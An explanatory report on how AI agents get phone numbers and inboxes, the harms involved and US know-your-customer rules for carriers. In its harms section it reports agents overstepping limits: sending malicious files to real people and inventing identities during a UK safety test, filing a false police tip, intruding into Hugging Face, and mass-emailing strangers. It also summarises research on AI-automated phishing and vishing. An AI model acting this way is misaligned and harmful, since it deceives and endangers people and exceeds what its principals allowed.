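# Accountability rules for AI agents with public phone numbers and email inboxes

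## How an AI agent gets a phone number and an inbox

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making a phone call or sending an email, without a person directing each step. Most agents run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. A chatbot drafts a message to a restaurant for its user to send, while an agent sends the message itself, reads the answer and replies. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

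Google introduced Duplex, an early system of this kind, in 2018. It phoned local businesses and held natural-sounding conversations, mostly to book tables and appointments, and for years it had few imitators. In 2026 Google, Meta and others added phone calls to general-purpose assistants, and start-ups began selling phone numbers and email inboxes for an agent's sole use. With these, an agent can contact anyone who has a phone or an inbox and receive calls and messages from anyone who finds its number or address.

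Fraud and nuisance traffic on telephone and email networks have led, over decades, to rules on who may hold a number, how a sender proves where a message came from, and who is liable when a call breaks the law. These rules were written for people, companies and dialling machines, not for software that chooses whom to call and decides what to say as it goes. Whether they can still be used to trace an unwanted call or email to someone accountable depends first on how the agent got its number or address.

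### Borrowed, shared and own addresses

Perera's *Can an AI agent have its own email address?* distinguishes three arrangements that people describe as giving an agent email. The post appeared on the blog of AgentMail, which sells one of the three, but the distinction is sound and also applies to telephones.

An agent with a borrowed address connects to the mailbox of the person it acts for and reads and sends email as that person. The recipient sees a familiar name and no sign of an agent. OpenAI's assistants, called Dots, work with email this way. The user connects an inbox, and the Dot can search it, for example, for a recent purchase that has since gone on sale. Google's Call for Me feature similarly places phone calls from the phone owner's own number.

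A borrowed address leads an outsider with a complaint straight to a real person, but it is hard to tell which messages in the account that person wrote. The principal also takes on a good deal of risk. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, points out that password resets for other services arrive by email, so someone who tricks the agent may be able to take over the principal's accounts on those services too.

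A shared address is a team mailbox, such as ops@company.com, used by several agents and employees. The address identifies the company, but the record does not show which agent or employee sent a message. Bad behavior by one agent also damages the reputation of all mail from that address.

An agent with its own address has a mailbox or phone number that no person or other agent uses. A program can create such a mailbox at AgentMail, without human action, by sending one request to the company's API (the interface that lets other programs use its service). The address uses either AgentMail's default domain or one the customer owns. According to Perera, the customer can also link the mailbox to a human owner who is responsible for it.

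That tie is optional. Mail from an agent at a company's own domain at least identifies the company, but mail from the default domain identifies only AgentMail, so the recipient has to rely on whatever AgentMail knows about its customer. A phone number shows even less, since it is only digits. Although an agent's own address gives the cleanest record of what that agent did, it can therefore also have the weakest visible link to a person.

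### What companies offer in late 2026

A channel provider is a company that supplies an agent's phone number or mailbox. Several young firms do only this. AgentPhone, founded in 2026, sells developers a phone number for each agent through one API, with voice calls, SMS, iMessage and WhatsApp, according to *AgentPhone*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator. The profile includes a promise of "no compliance headaches", which suggests that the developer expects AgentPhone to deal with the telephone rules. One customer has built a recruiting agent that messages and screens job candidates.

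Inkbox gives each agent an email address, a phone number, iMessage and a permanent internet address, along with an encrypted store for passwords. Its founders explain in Y Combinator's *Inkbox* that they had been building agents that operate websites, and the agents kept getting stuck when a site sent a confirmation email or a login code. A good part of the demand for agent mailboxes comes from this problem, because many websites require new users to receive a code.

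Nylas, which sells email and calendar APIs to software developers, offers Agent Accounts in beta. Each account is a mailbox with its own calendar. The customer can set rules for it, such as a list of permitted or forbidden correspondents, and the system logs every rule that is triggered and what it did to the message. The setup guide begins with a choice between giving the agent access to a person's inbox and giving it its own.

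Consumer assistants are meant for a much wider public. Meta's Muse can phone restaurants, insurers, cable companies and other US businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). According to the same article, Grok Bot calls businesses and individuals who have consented, Anthropic's Claude can call through outside services such as AgentPhone, and Google is exploring calls to a user's friends and family.

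Google's Gemini makes phone calls through a feature called Tasks, which has Duplex built in, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that Tasks became free in the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India on November 17, 2026, and that users can also send it requests by text or email. Calling works only in the United States, according to 何 (2026) in *Google整合Gemini與Duplex 推AI代打電話預約功能*.

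OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, adds that Dots will soon get their own email addresses, so that users can copy them in on scheduling threads. This would move a mass-market product from borrowed addresses towards addresses of its own.

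There are few published figures on scale. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, which predates the Gemini version, says Duplex had completed more than a million bookings since launch. AgentPhone names some customers, including teams at Replit and LangChain, but gives no total.

### The chain of parties

Several companies stand between the principal and the person who answers the phone. The agent platform runs the agent's software, and the channel provider supplies the number or mailbox. In the US, phone companies receive numbers in blocks, so a channel provider that isn't a phone company rents them from a wholesale carrier, which remains the holder of record. (One carrier, Telnyx, has built a signup for agents themselves.) Other carriers then pass the call to the recipient's phone company.

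Each company typically knows its immediate neighbours well and everyone else poorly.

| Party | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The task, the platform, the intended recipient | Which carriers handle the call |
| Agent platform | The principal's account and payment details, the task, the conversation | Whether the principal gave a true name or purpose |
| Channel provider | Its paying customer, the numbers or addresses in use, the volume of traffic | The principal, if the customer is a platform or developer |
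| Wholesale carrier | The channel provider, call times and destinations | The agent, the platform, the principal |
| Other carriers on the route | The carrier that handed over the call, the caller ID | Who ordered the call, and that software is speaking |
| Recipient | The number or address on the screen, and what the agent tells them | Nearly everything else |

The chain varies in length, and one company may be both platform and channel provider. Call for Me uses the user's own number, so the user's mobile carrier presumably sees an ordinary call from a subscriber. The chain can also include unexpected parties. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal Meta posts according to which human contractors had placed some of Muse's calls. Meta employees raised privacy concerns, which is understandable because a contractor who calls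 an insurer for a stranger needs some of that stranger's details.

### Telephone and email terms, and who controls what

The originating provider is the phone company that first puts a call onto the public network. It may be the channel provider or the wholesale carrier behind it. It matters because it is closer to the caller than any company later on the call's route.

A robocall is a call that a machine places automatically or that uses a recorded or artificial voice. Many are legal, such as a pharmacy's reminder that a prescription is ready. A single call made in a synthetic voice to book an appointment also fits the definition, although it has little in common with the mass sales calls that gave robocalls a bad name.

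Spoofing means showing the recipient a caller ID or sender address that is not the true origin. US law forbids phone spoofing only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, so a doctor may call a patient from a personal phone and display the clinic's number. Email is even less restrictive by design, because the sender fills in the "From" line and checks on its accuracy were added later.

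Two federal agencies and the companies that run mailboxes share control over phone calls and email in the US. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone companies and the use of numbers, and writes the detailed rules on automated and artificial-voice calls. It can fine callers and shut a provider out of the network, but it has almost no role in email. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive conduct by businesses, runs the national Do Not Call list and enforces the CAN-SPAM Act, the main US law on commercial email. It cannot act against phone companies in their role as common carriers, meaning firms that must carry everyone's calls. Nobody licenses email senders. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other mailbox companies decide for themselves which messages to deliver to the inbox, send to the spam folder or refuse, so in practice a sender who wants to reach ordinary people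 has to meet their conditions.

### A restaurant booking by phone

Suppose a person in Chicago asks Gemini to book a table for two at seven on Friday. Before the call, the user approves a brief that limits what the agent may agree to, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026). At this stage, a rule could already require the platform to keep the brief as evidence of who ordered the call and on what terms.

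The platform then decides whether to call at all. In the original version, Google's assistant tried online booking partners first and phoned only if that failed, Fortune (2019) reported. Google gives businesses a list of the reasons it will call, and has voluntarily promised to limit repeat calls for the same information and to avoid calling late at night or early in the morning. State and local laws seem to have influenced where the service operates. In 2019 it excluded seven states, and a spokesperson told Fortune that Google wanted to respect local and state laws. By November 2026 Kentucky and Texas were no longer excluded, but Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska still were, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*. Rules on where, when and how often an agent may call would apply at this stage, before the agent places a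 call.

Next, the call needs a number to display, which may be the user's own or one that the platform holds or rents. The relevant rules cover the caller's right to use that number and what the channel provider must find out about its customer. Engage Web, a British marketing agency, notes that Google publishes the numbers from which its assistant calls businesses. A restaurant can check a caller's number against that list, but a match is weak proof that the call is from Google because numbers can be spoofed.

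The originating provider now puts the call onto the network. It can vouch for the caller ID with a digital signature. Carriers further along the route can check the signature, refuse traffic from providers they do not trust, or have the restaurant's phone display a spam warning. Most existing telephone rules apply at this stage, to companies that never hear the conversation.

When the restaurant answers, the agent works through any menu and hold music by itself. Once a person comes on the line, it says that it is an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) describes this introduction for the version on Google's Pixel phones. The user can follow a live transcript and take over the call. A disclosure rule would govern the introduction, and it would have to settle whether the agent must name who it is calling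 for or only say that it is a machine. State laws on recording calls may apply to the transcript.

An AI may also answer the restaurant's phone. Slang AI's *Google Business Profile* warns businesses that use the company's AI phone concierge that it will pick up when Google's automated system calls to check opening hours, and that the mismatch between the two systems can put wrong information in the public listing.

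If a restaurant has no table at seven but offers one at 7:30, whether the agent may accept depends on its instructions. The agent cannot give a card number or pay over the phone, according to GeekRadar, so the call stops if the restaurant wants a deposit. Steele describes a less strict limit for Tasks as a whole, under which Gemini needs human approval before it gives out payment or private account details. Under either account, Google sets the limit, and a rival platform could set a different one. A rule here would specify which of an agent's promises bind its principal, and who bears the loss if the agent misheard the date or nobody turns up.

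Google says a restaurant that wants no more of its calls can tell the caller "Please stop calling my business" or turn the calls off in its Google profile. Either step stops only Google's calls. To stop calls from every agent, the restaurant would also have to find and follow the procedures at Meta and every other platform, unless a rule created a shared opt-out list.

### A request for quotes by email

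A small firm might give its agent a mailbox to request quotes from caterers. One API request creates the mailbox, and a rule could require the channel provider to identify a responsible person before that request succeeds. The agent then writes its messages and passes them to the provider to send. Volume limits would fit well here, since software such as Nylas's rules can already block an outgoing message and log the reason.

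From here, the channel provider's mail server contacts the caterer's mail server directly, without the chain of carriers or the licensed originating provider that a phone call involves. Anyone with a domain and a server can send email this way. The receiving server checks the message's authenticity against records that the sending domain's owner has published, and the caterer's mailbox company then decides where to put the message. Unlike a phone carrier, that company can examine the whole message before the recipient sees it, so its conditions for senders matter more at this stage than any statute.

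A caterer who receives an AI agent's request for quotes sees an email address and whatever the agent wrote. The CAN-SPAM Act requires a valid postal address and a way to opt out only in email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote something, which probably excludes a request for quotes. A duty to disclose that an AI wrote the message would need another legal basis.

When the caterer replies, the agent reads the message and acts on it. It could also act on a message from anyone else who has the address, including a stranger who writes instructions in the hope that the agent will obey them. Rules on how platforms must guard their agents would apply to this incoming mail. The mailbox also receives login codes, so the agent can use it to open an account with a catering marketplace, and from there perhaps one with a payment service. If nobody tied the mailbox to a human owner at the start,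 those accounts may have no identified person behind them either.

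## The harms the rules have to prevent

The harms agents cause by phone and email are easiest to sort by what the principal wanted. A fraudster wants the recipient's money or data, and a harasser wants to wear the recipient down. Most principals want only a restaurant reservation or an answer to a question, but many such requests at once, or one pursued too persistently, can overwhelm the people who have to respond. In a few cases, an agent has contacted people or taken other actions without being asked to by its principal.

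Rules on unwanted calls mostly work by finding and punishing the person responsible. This approach suits fraud and harassment better than it suits overuse, where everyone may have behaved reasonably, or unrequested actions by an agent, which may surprise the principal as much as the recipient.

### Fraud

Deceptive calls used AI voices before agents were common. In 2024, a recorded call that cloned President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary. An agent can also research the person it contacts, answer questions and keep a conversation going for weeks. Researchers have tested how well this works.

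In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues tested software that sends phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. The software searched the web for information about each target, then wrote and sent an email to match. Among recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic phishing email. The study had only 101 participants in four groups, so the comparison with the experts is rough.

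In a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. The AI only wrote the emails, so the result is evidence about the quality of the text, not about what an agent can do alone.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that phones people and tries to talk them into revealing confidential information. The researchers tested it on 240 participants who played employees of an invented company. About half revealed information they were supposed to protect, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. Real employees might be more careful, since they would have real secrets to protect and could lose their jobs.

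Romance scams work more slowly, because the scammer builds up trust before asking for anything. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan, Rozenfeld and colleagues had a small group of participants exchange text messages with human and AI operators. The participants didn't know which was which. When the operators then asked them to install a harmless app, 46% agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human's.

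Nobody in these experiments lost money, and a click or an installed app is only the first step of a theft. But the models are now well out of date, so current agents may be more effective. The main lesson for rule-makers is that tailored scams can be much harder for a phone company to notice, because they can succeed with fewer calls. A crude phone scam needs enormous numbers of calls because nearly everyone hangs up, but a fraudster can make a living from far fewer if a tailored approach works on even a tenth of its targets.

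### Deliberate harassment

The clearest accounts of harassment by AI agents come from South Korea. Pickle, an app from a company that Koreans founded in the United States, phones businesses and public offices for its users. The user types in a question and can follow the call live or read a summary afterwards (안, 2026, *"고객님, AI세요?"⋯통신사, AI에이전트 전화에 어떻게 대응하나*).

In December 2026 an anonymous member of Blind, an online forum for employees, boasted about using an AI agent's phone calls to harass officials. According to 김 (2026), in *"AI전화로 공무원 괴롭히는 거 개꿀"…'AI비서' 부작용 '골머리'*, the member waits until an official turns down a request, then has the agent phone that official over and over with questions about laws and regulations. The member claimed to have taken up five hours of one official's time in a single day. Another official replied that people with questions about welfare or permits had to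 wait those five hours, and that three such callers could paralyse a local office with three staff at its counter.

The post is anonymous and the five hours are the writer's own figure, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. 이데일리's *"챗GPT는 아니라던데?" 따지고…'AI 비서' 시켜 무한 전화 민원* (2026) appeared on November 16, about three weeks before the post, and its headline describes people ordering AI assistants to make endless complaint calls.

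An agent makes harassment take less of the harasser's time. Someone who wanted to waste an hour of an official's time by phone used to have to spend an hour on the call too, so most people with a grudge soon gave up. An agent can stay on the line all day while its principal does something else.

In response, the Korea Consumer Agency, which handles disputes between consumers and businesses, decided not to tell AI callers whether a case exists, how it is going or what the other side has submitted. The decision applies even if the agent gives a case number or claims to be authorised by the person it represents. An internal instruction at the Korean labour ministry's call centre lets staff hang up on an agent when the enquiry seems to involve personal information.

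Both measures protect personal data, but neither would do much to stop the caller on Blind. An agent that asks about laws and regulations doesn't need anyone's file, so the official has no privacy reason to end the call. US law has a similar gap. Phoning someone repeatedly "solely to harass" them is a federal crime, but a principal whose agent asks real questions about a real application can say the aim was to get answers.

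An office that refused all calls from agents would also shut out people who have good reason to use one, such as someone who cannot speak easily on the phone. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, raises the possibility that accepting an agent's call might be a "reasonable adjustment", which British law requires service providers to make for disabled people, but worries that people will abuse the argument. To stop harassment without turning away legitimate callers, an office therefore needs some way to limit the time one principal can take up, whoever or whatever is speaking.

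### Overuse by people who mean no harm

Meta launched Muse in Britain on November 24, 2026. Four days later, the Guardian reported that AI agents were disrupting restaurant bookings. Other outlets soon retold the story, including 24 Канал in *ШІ-боти почали зривати бронювання в ресторанах, і власники повертаються до телефонів* (2026). The story centers on a call to Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant in London. Its co-owner Dave Strauss heard a very realistic but slightly off voice and asked whether the caller was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI ..." (Faisal, 2026, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*). Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again.

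Nobody has confirmed that Muse, an obvious candidate, made the call, as Kowalski (2026) points out in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*. Muse phoned only US businesses in mid-November, so another product is at least as likely to have made it. Much of the remaining trouble involves websites. The booking platform Resy banned bots after agents refreshed its pages thousands of times and took every free table. British operators report automated enquiries by phone as well as online, but nobody has published industry figures, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). The evidence that British restaurants receive large numbers of automated calls is therefore one well-described call and a number of general complaints.

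Some owners now want to rely less on online booking. Jeremy King, who runs several London restaurants, said diners would find it much easier to get a prime table by phoning, and Strauss would drop online booking altogether if possible. This may work against agents that can only use websites, but staff would have to answer the calls from agents that can phone.

British regulators had talked to Meta before the launch. The Competition and Markets Authority obtained fairer terms and conditions, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, obtained a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. These measures mainly protect Muse's users and people whose data it handles, and they don't give a restaurant any new way to refuse or limit calls.

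American restaurateurs have more specific complaints. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, told the food site Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, according to Barmann (2026) in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*. One example is a table for five booked for a party of two. Other managers complain about emails, such as seven-paragraph demands for an explanation and compensation after a wait for a table, or pleas to change a booking because someone is dying. Customers probably sent many of these themselves after a chatbot wrote them. An agent with its own inbox could also send the emails, read the replies and argue back, with no further effort from the customer.

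Korean companies have had the same problem in their call centres. The mobile carriers SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus and the internet company Naver now restrict what an AI agent can do by phone for a customer. 안 reports that the companies cannot verify that the account holder authorised the agent, and that some agents repeat questions or ask pointless ones while other customers wait. Staff still answer agents' general questions, but if an enquiry requires an identity check, the company phones the account holder. The government is considering an amendment to its AI law that would define agents and set rules for them.

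An agent can get stuck in such a loop even when its principal means no harm. One person quoted by 김 (2026), in *"회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유*, had told an AI caller that for privacy reasons the customer must make the call personally. The agent then asked what it could find out without personal data, and kept asking. To the person answering, this call could sound the same as the ones described on Blind. The calls differ in the principal's instructions, which usually only the principal and the agent platform have.

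### The iLands emails

In the best-documented case of overuse, AI agents from the platform iLands began filling the email inboxes of journalists, lawyers and academics with offers in September 2026. People use iLands to create agents that look for paid work online and spend their earnings on the computing power that keeps them running.

Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, was among the first to describe spam from AI agents. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that he received over a dozen emails in three days, all from the domain iLands.app and most offering to do his research for about $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers, including a $20 fact check, descriptions of footage from exposed surveillance cameras, and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works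 on the ethics of AI, estimated that he received about 40 emails in a week, some less than half an hour apart.

The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". The company added an unsubscribe link, which covers either one email or all mail from the platform, and said it was reviewing limits on how often agents may write and how many may approach the same person. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* that the service displayed more than 70,000 active agents on September 16. Antipov adds that some agents promised not to write again unless they got an answer, then repeated their offer without one.

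If Tang's account is right, nobody decided to send Sebo 40 emails. Many agents with the same goal searched for people who might be interested in them, and an expert on AI consciousness was an obvious choice. Nearly all the emails began with a reference to Sebo's research, so they looked personal. A cap on each agent's emails might not have helped, because the burden came from many agents choosing the same person, and only iLands could see all the agents and stop them.

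The emails are better described as overuse than as unrequested action, because people had set up these agents to earn money and writing to strangers is an ordinary way to look for work. Given Tang's statement, though, they come close to being unrequested action.

### Actions nobody asked for

In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier, one of the researchers behind the 101-person phishing experiment, published two emails from AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first came from an agent that called itself Tenner and said it was a copy of Anthropic's Claude. It had received a server, a small budget and 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules barred it from using its operator's identity, from forging documents or getting around identity verification, and from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. The agent probably decided on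 its own to write to Schneier, since nothing in the email suggests that the operator chose him and the agent asked for no money.

Tenner reported that identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours", but this was because other obstacles stopped it first. These included puzzles meant to keep out bots, sites that block traffic from data centres, minimum account ages and payment services that take days to release money. Tenner's own rules also forbade it to defeat identity verification, so its experience can't show whether a determined agent would get through.

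Email was much less of an obstacle. Tenner said it set up a working address on its own server without paying for a domain or giving a card or phone number. It said six of the seven receiving servers it tried accepted its messages, and the seventh refused because the sending computer had no registered host name. The agent behind the second email used a relay service because, it wrote, its own server could not deliver to most mail providers. Schneier (2026) called the emails "vaguely coherent" and did not check these claims. The claims suggest that whether an unidentified agent can get mail delivered depends on which mail companies it writes to, and that no identity check prevents it.

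Tenner also complained that websites block an agent that admits to being an AI just as they block one that hides it. If that is generally true, an agent gains nothing by disclosing that it is an AI, which is a problem for any rule that relies on agents to identify themselves.

Schneier's two correspondents wrote openly and did no damage. In a more troubling case from July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The agent used a web form, but a tip line that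 takes calls or emails would face the same risk.

Later that month, an agent tried to deceive people directly during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and safety filters off. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). One used a file-transfer service to send messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. An agent also created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who refused its malicious change.

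The institute attributed this behaviour to the difficulty of the tasks, the agents' persistence, and mistakes in the set-up that led some agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute tested versions of the models that are not on sale, and it saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside evaluations.

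That same month, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion shows how far an agent may go to reach a goal, but it did not involve calls or emails to strangers.

Of these incidents, only the emails to Schneier involved email, and none involved a phone. The tests are still relevant, because an agent that invents people to pressure a software maintainer could do the same with a set of mailboxes or phone numbers. But there is little evidence so far that agents in everyday use make harmful calls that nobody requested, so rules against this kind of harm are based more on caution than on recorded complaints.

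### Where the comparison with robocalls fails

Most US rules took shape in response to the classic robocall operation, which plays one recording to as many people as possible, often behind a false caller ID. One car-warranty scheme that the FCC fined in 2023 placed more than five billion calls in three months. Such traffic is easy to spot because a single source places thousands of calls in quick succession, most last a few seconds, and the people who answer report the same script.

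In early December, a Korean recruiter described a call from an applicant's AI assistant. The recruiter had texted interview dates to applicants that morning. In the afternoon the assistant phoned, explained which applicant it was calling for, and asked whether the interview could move. The recruiter said yes, and the assistant promised to pass this on. The call was truthful, it concerned one person's real business, and the applicant wanted it. It still flustered the recruiter, who thought less of the applicant for not bothering to phone.

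Few people would want a rule against that call, but more burdensome contacts can look much the same from the outside, as the cases below show.

| Case | Was the content false? | Number of contacts | Did a principal want them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic scam robocalls | Yes | Millions of near-identical calls | Yes, the scammer |
| AI assistant's call to the recruiter | No | One | Yes, the applicant |
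| AI caller at Bouchon Racine | Apparently not, but it admitted to being an AI only when asked | One reported | Presumably, a diner |
| iLands emails to Sebo | Mostly offers and requests for money or conversation | About 40 in a week, from many agents | Only as part of a general goal of earning money |
| Calls to the Korean official | Not necessarily | Enough to fill five hours, by the principal's account | Yes, in order to harass |

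Phone companies would have little chance of spotting most of these contacts. Neither five hours of calls to one government office nor a single call to a restaurant is unusual on a phone network. A filter that looks for false caller IDs would miss an agent calling from its own number. Checking the content of the calls would not help either, because the questions that wasted the official's afternoon might be sensible if someone asked them once.

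The comparison is strongest for fraud. A criminal who uses agents still needs phone numbers and has a reason to hide, so checks on customers and tools for tracing calls remain useful, even if smaller and better-targeted campaigns trigger fewer alerts. The comparison is weakest for overuse. Kowalski notes that Meta's help page lists a limit of 20 Muse calls a day. Users could stay far below that limit, and a popular restaurant could still have to answer fifty calls in an evening, each from a different user with a genuine request and a right to make it.

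## Verifying who is behind an agent before it gets a number or mailbox

Companies that supply phone numbers and mailboxes can find out who a customer is before the first call or email goes out. US banks must already collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from anyone who opens an account, check these details, and keep them for five years after the account closes. This duty is called "know your customer" (KYC). US phone companies have a much vaguer KYC duty, and US law puts none on email companies.

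### A duty without a list of steps

FCC rule 47 CFR 64.1200(n)(4) requires the originating phone company to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls over its network. These measures include knowing its customers and taking reasonable care that nobody uses its service for illegal traffic.

When the FCC adopted the rule in 2020, it chose not to require specific steps because providers differ in size and in the customers they serve. It later added that fixed requirements would give illegal callers a "playbook". A provider could choose its own methods as long as they actually restricted illegal calling. The FCC wrote that it did "not expect perfection", because a clever caller might escape detection for a while.

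A provider can't be sure from these statements alone that it complies. "Effective" could describe its overall record, in which case stopping nearly every illegal caller is enough, or the check on each customer, in which case a single fraudster who gets through proves a violation. The rule also doesn't specify whether a provider has to see an identity document. In 2024 Nathan Simington, then an FCC commissioner, complained that providers could not tell whether they now had to introduce identity checks and, if so, to what standard.

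### The accusation against Telnyx

Telnyx, a carrier that sells internet-based calling to developers, was the first company the FCC tried to fine specifically for weak know-your-customer (KYC) checks. On February 6, 2024, someone opened two Telnyx accounts, which the FCC calls the MarioCop accounts after their email addresses. For each account, Telnyx had a name, a physical address, an email address and an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), but no phone number.

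The FCC thought several details about Telnyx's customers should have made the company suspicious. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), their physical address was a Sheraton hotel in Canada, while their IP addresses were in Britain. National Law Review's *Dumbest Scheme Ever* points out that their email domain, mariocop123.com, belonged to no known business. The customers also paid in Bitcoin, although the FCC did not count this as a violation.

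Telnyx had an outside vendor screen both accounts, and the vendor found no link to earlier wrongdoing, according to Devine, Bagg and Smith in *HWG LLP Client Advisory*. This kind of check catches people who reuse details already linked to wrongdoing, but it is much less useful against newly invented details.

The calls began the same day. An artificial voice greeted recipients by first name and claimed to be calling for the FCC's "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist. One person who pressed 1 reached a live caller, who demanded they pay $1,000 in Google gift cards to avoid jail. More than a dozen FCC employees and some of their relatives reported calls. Telnyx noticed one of the accounts during a routine review of new users, blocked both within 17 hours of the first call, and reported the incident to the FCC. The accounts had made 1,797 calls before Telnyx blocked them.

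On February 4, 2025, the FCC proposed fining Telnyx LLC $4,492,500 for alleged know-your-customer (KYC) violations. It had no set fine for KYC violations, so it borrowed one from a related rule that bars providers from accepting calls from any provider not listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. That fine starts at $2,500 per call, and the FCC multiplied it by 1,797. The proposal is a notice of apparent liability, an accusation that the company can answer before the FCC decides. It is "not a final Commission action", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025) explains.

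Telnyx's lawyers answered three weeks later in a letter that Casem (2025) published as *Notice of Apparent Liability*. They argued that the FCC was demanding perfection, which it had said it did not expect. They wrote that Telnyx blocked about half of all attempted signups and that only about 0.2% of its customers had ever been subject to a traceback, in which investigators follow a suspicious call back to its source. New accounts could make no more than ten calls at once, which the lawyers called normal for a small business. They also counted only 1,117 completed calls, which at $2,500 each would come to about $2.8 million. Finally, they objected that the FCC's examples of adequate checks came from a settlement with another provider, Lingo Telecom, six months after the MarioCop calls.

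The point about timing is good because Telnyx could not have followed examples that did not exist yet. The point about perfection is less convincing because Telnyx already had the hotel address and the British IP addresses, and it did not need official guidance to compare them. Either detail alone could be innocent, since business travellers stay in hotels and many people hide their location online. But the two together, with an unknown email domain, were a reason to ask for more proof.

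Telnyx (2026) told the Supreme Court in a February 2026 brief that the FCC had still not decided the case against it and never had to. The brief was for a separate case about whether the FCC may fine companies without a jury. Meanwhile, the company said, it had lost customers and, for about a year, its membership in the industry group that traces illegal calls. The FCC had also cited the Telnyx case as an example of action against "bad actors", and TCPAWorld's *Telnyx Tells FCC to Back Off* (2025) describes the company's objection to that label.

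The FCC never found the callers. Telnyx cooperated and answered subpoenas, but investigators could not identify who opened either account. A verified name would have given them a lead, even if better checks had not kept the caller off the network.

### What the FCC proposed in April 2026

The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a notice adopted on April 30, describes a much more specific duty. Originating providers would have to collect and verify certain information before a customer could make calls.

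| | Every new or renewing customer | High-volume customers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Name, physical address, government-issued ID number, a second phone number | Intended use of the service, IP address from which each call comes |
| Proof | Supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID | Company formation papers, proof of good standing, outside records of the address, confirmation that the phone number is active, a website or shopfront |

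The FCC has never defined "high volume". In the notice, it suggests the term means more calls than an individual would make from a personal account, and asks whether the threshold should be clearer.

Red flags that would call for a closer look at any customer include a virtual office given as a physical address, a recently created email address or website, a company not registered in the state where it claims to be, and payment by untraceable means such as cryptocurrency. The MarioCop accounts would have raised at least two of these red flags.

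Providers might also have to check customers again later. They could do this when traffic looks wrong, for example when a US company's calls start coming from a foreign IP address or a dormant account suddenly makes large numbers of calls. The other option is to check regularly, perhaps every year. Providers would keep the records for four years after a customer leaves, to match the time limit for penalizing spoofing and intentional robocall violations.

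In the notice, the FCC mostly asks questions, and it has drafted rule text only for the fine. A provider would be fined $2,500 per call for a KYC violation, the rate the FCC used against Telnyx. The FCC prefers this to a fine per customer because the penalty grows with the number of illegal calls. A provider that let a fraudster make 40 targeted calls would face a fine of $100,000, probably far more than it earned from the customer. The fine could therefore also deter carelessness about small-scale fraud, if someone notices and traces the fraud.

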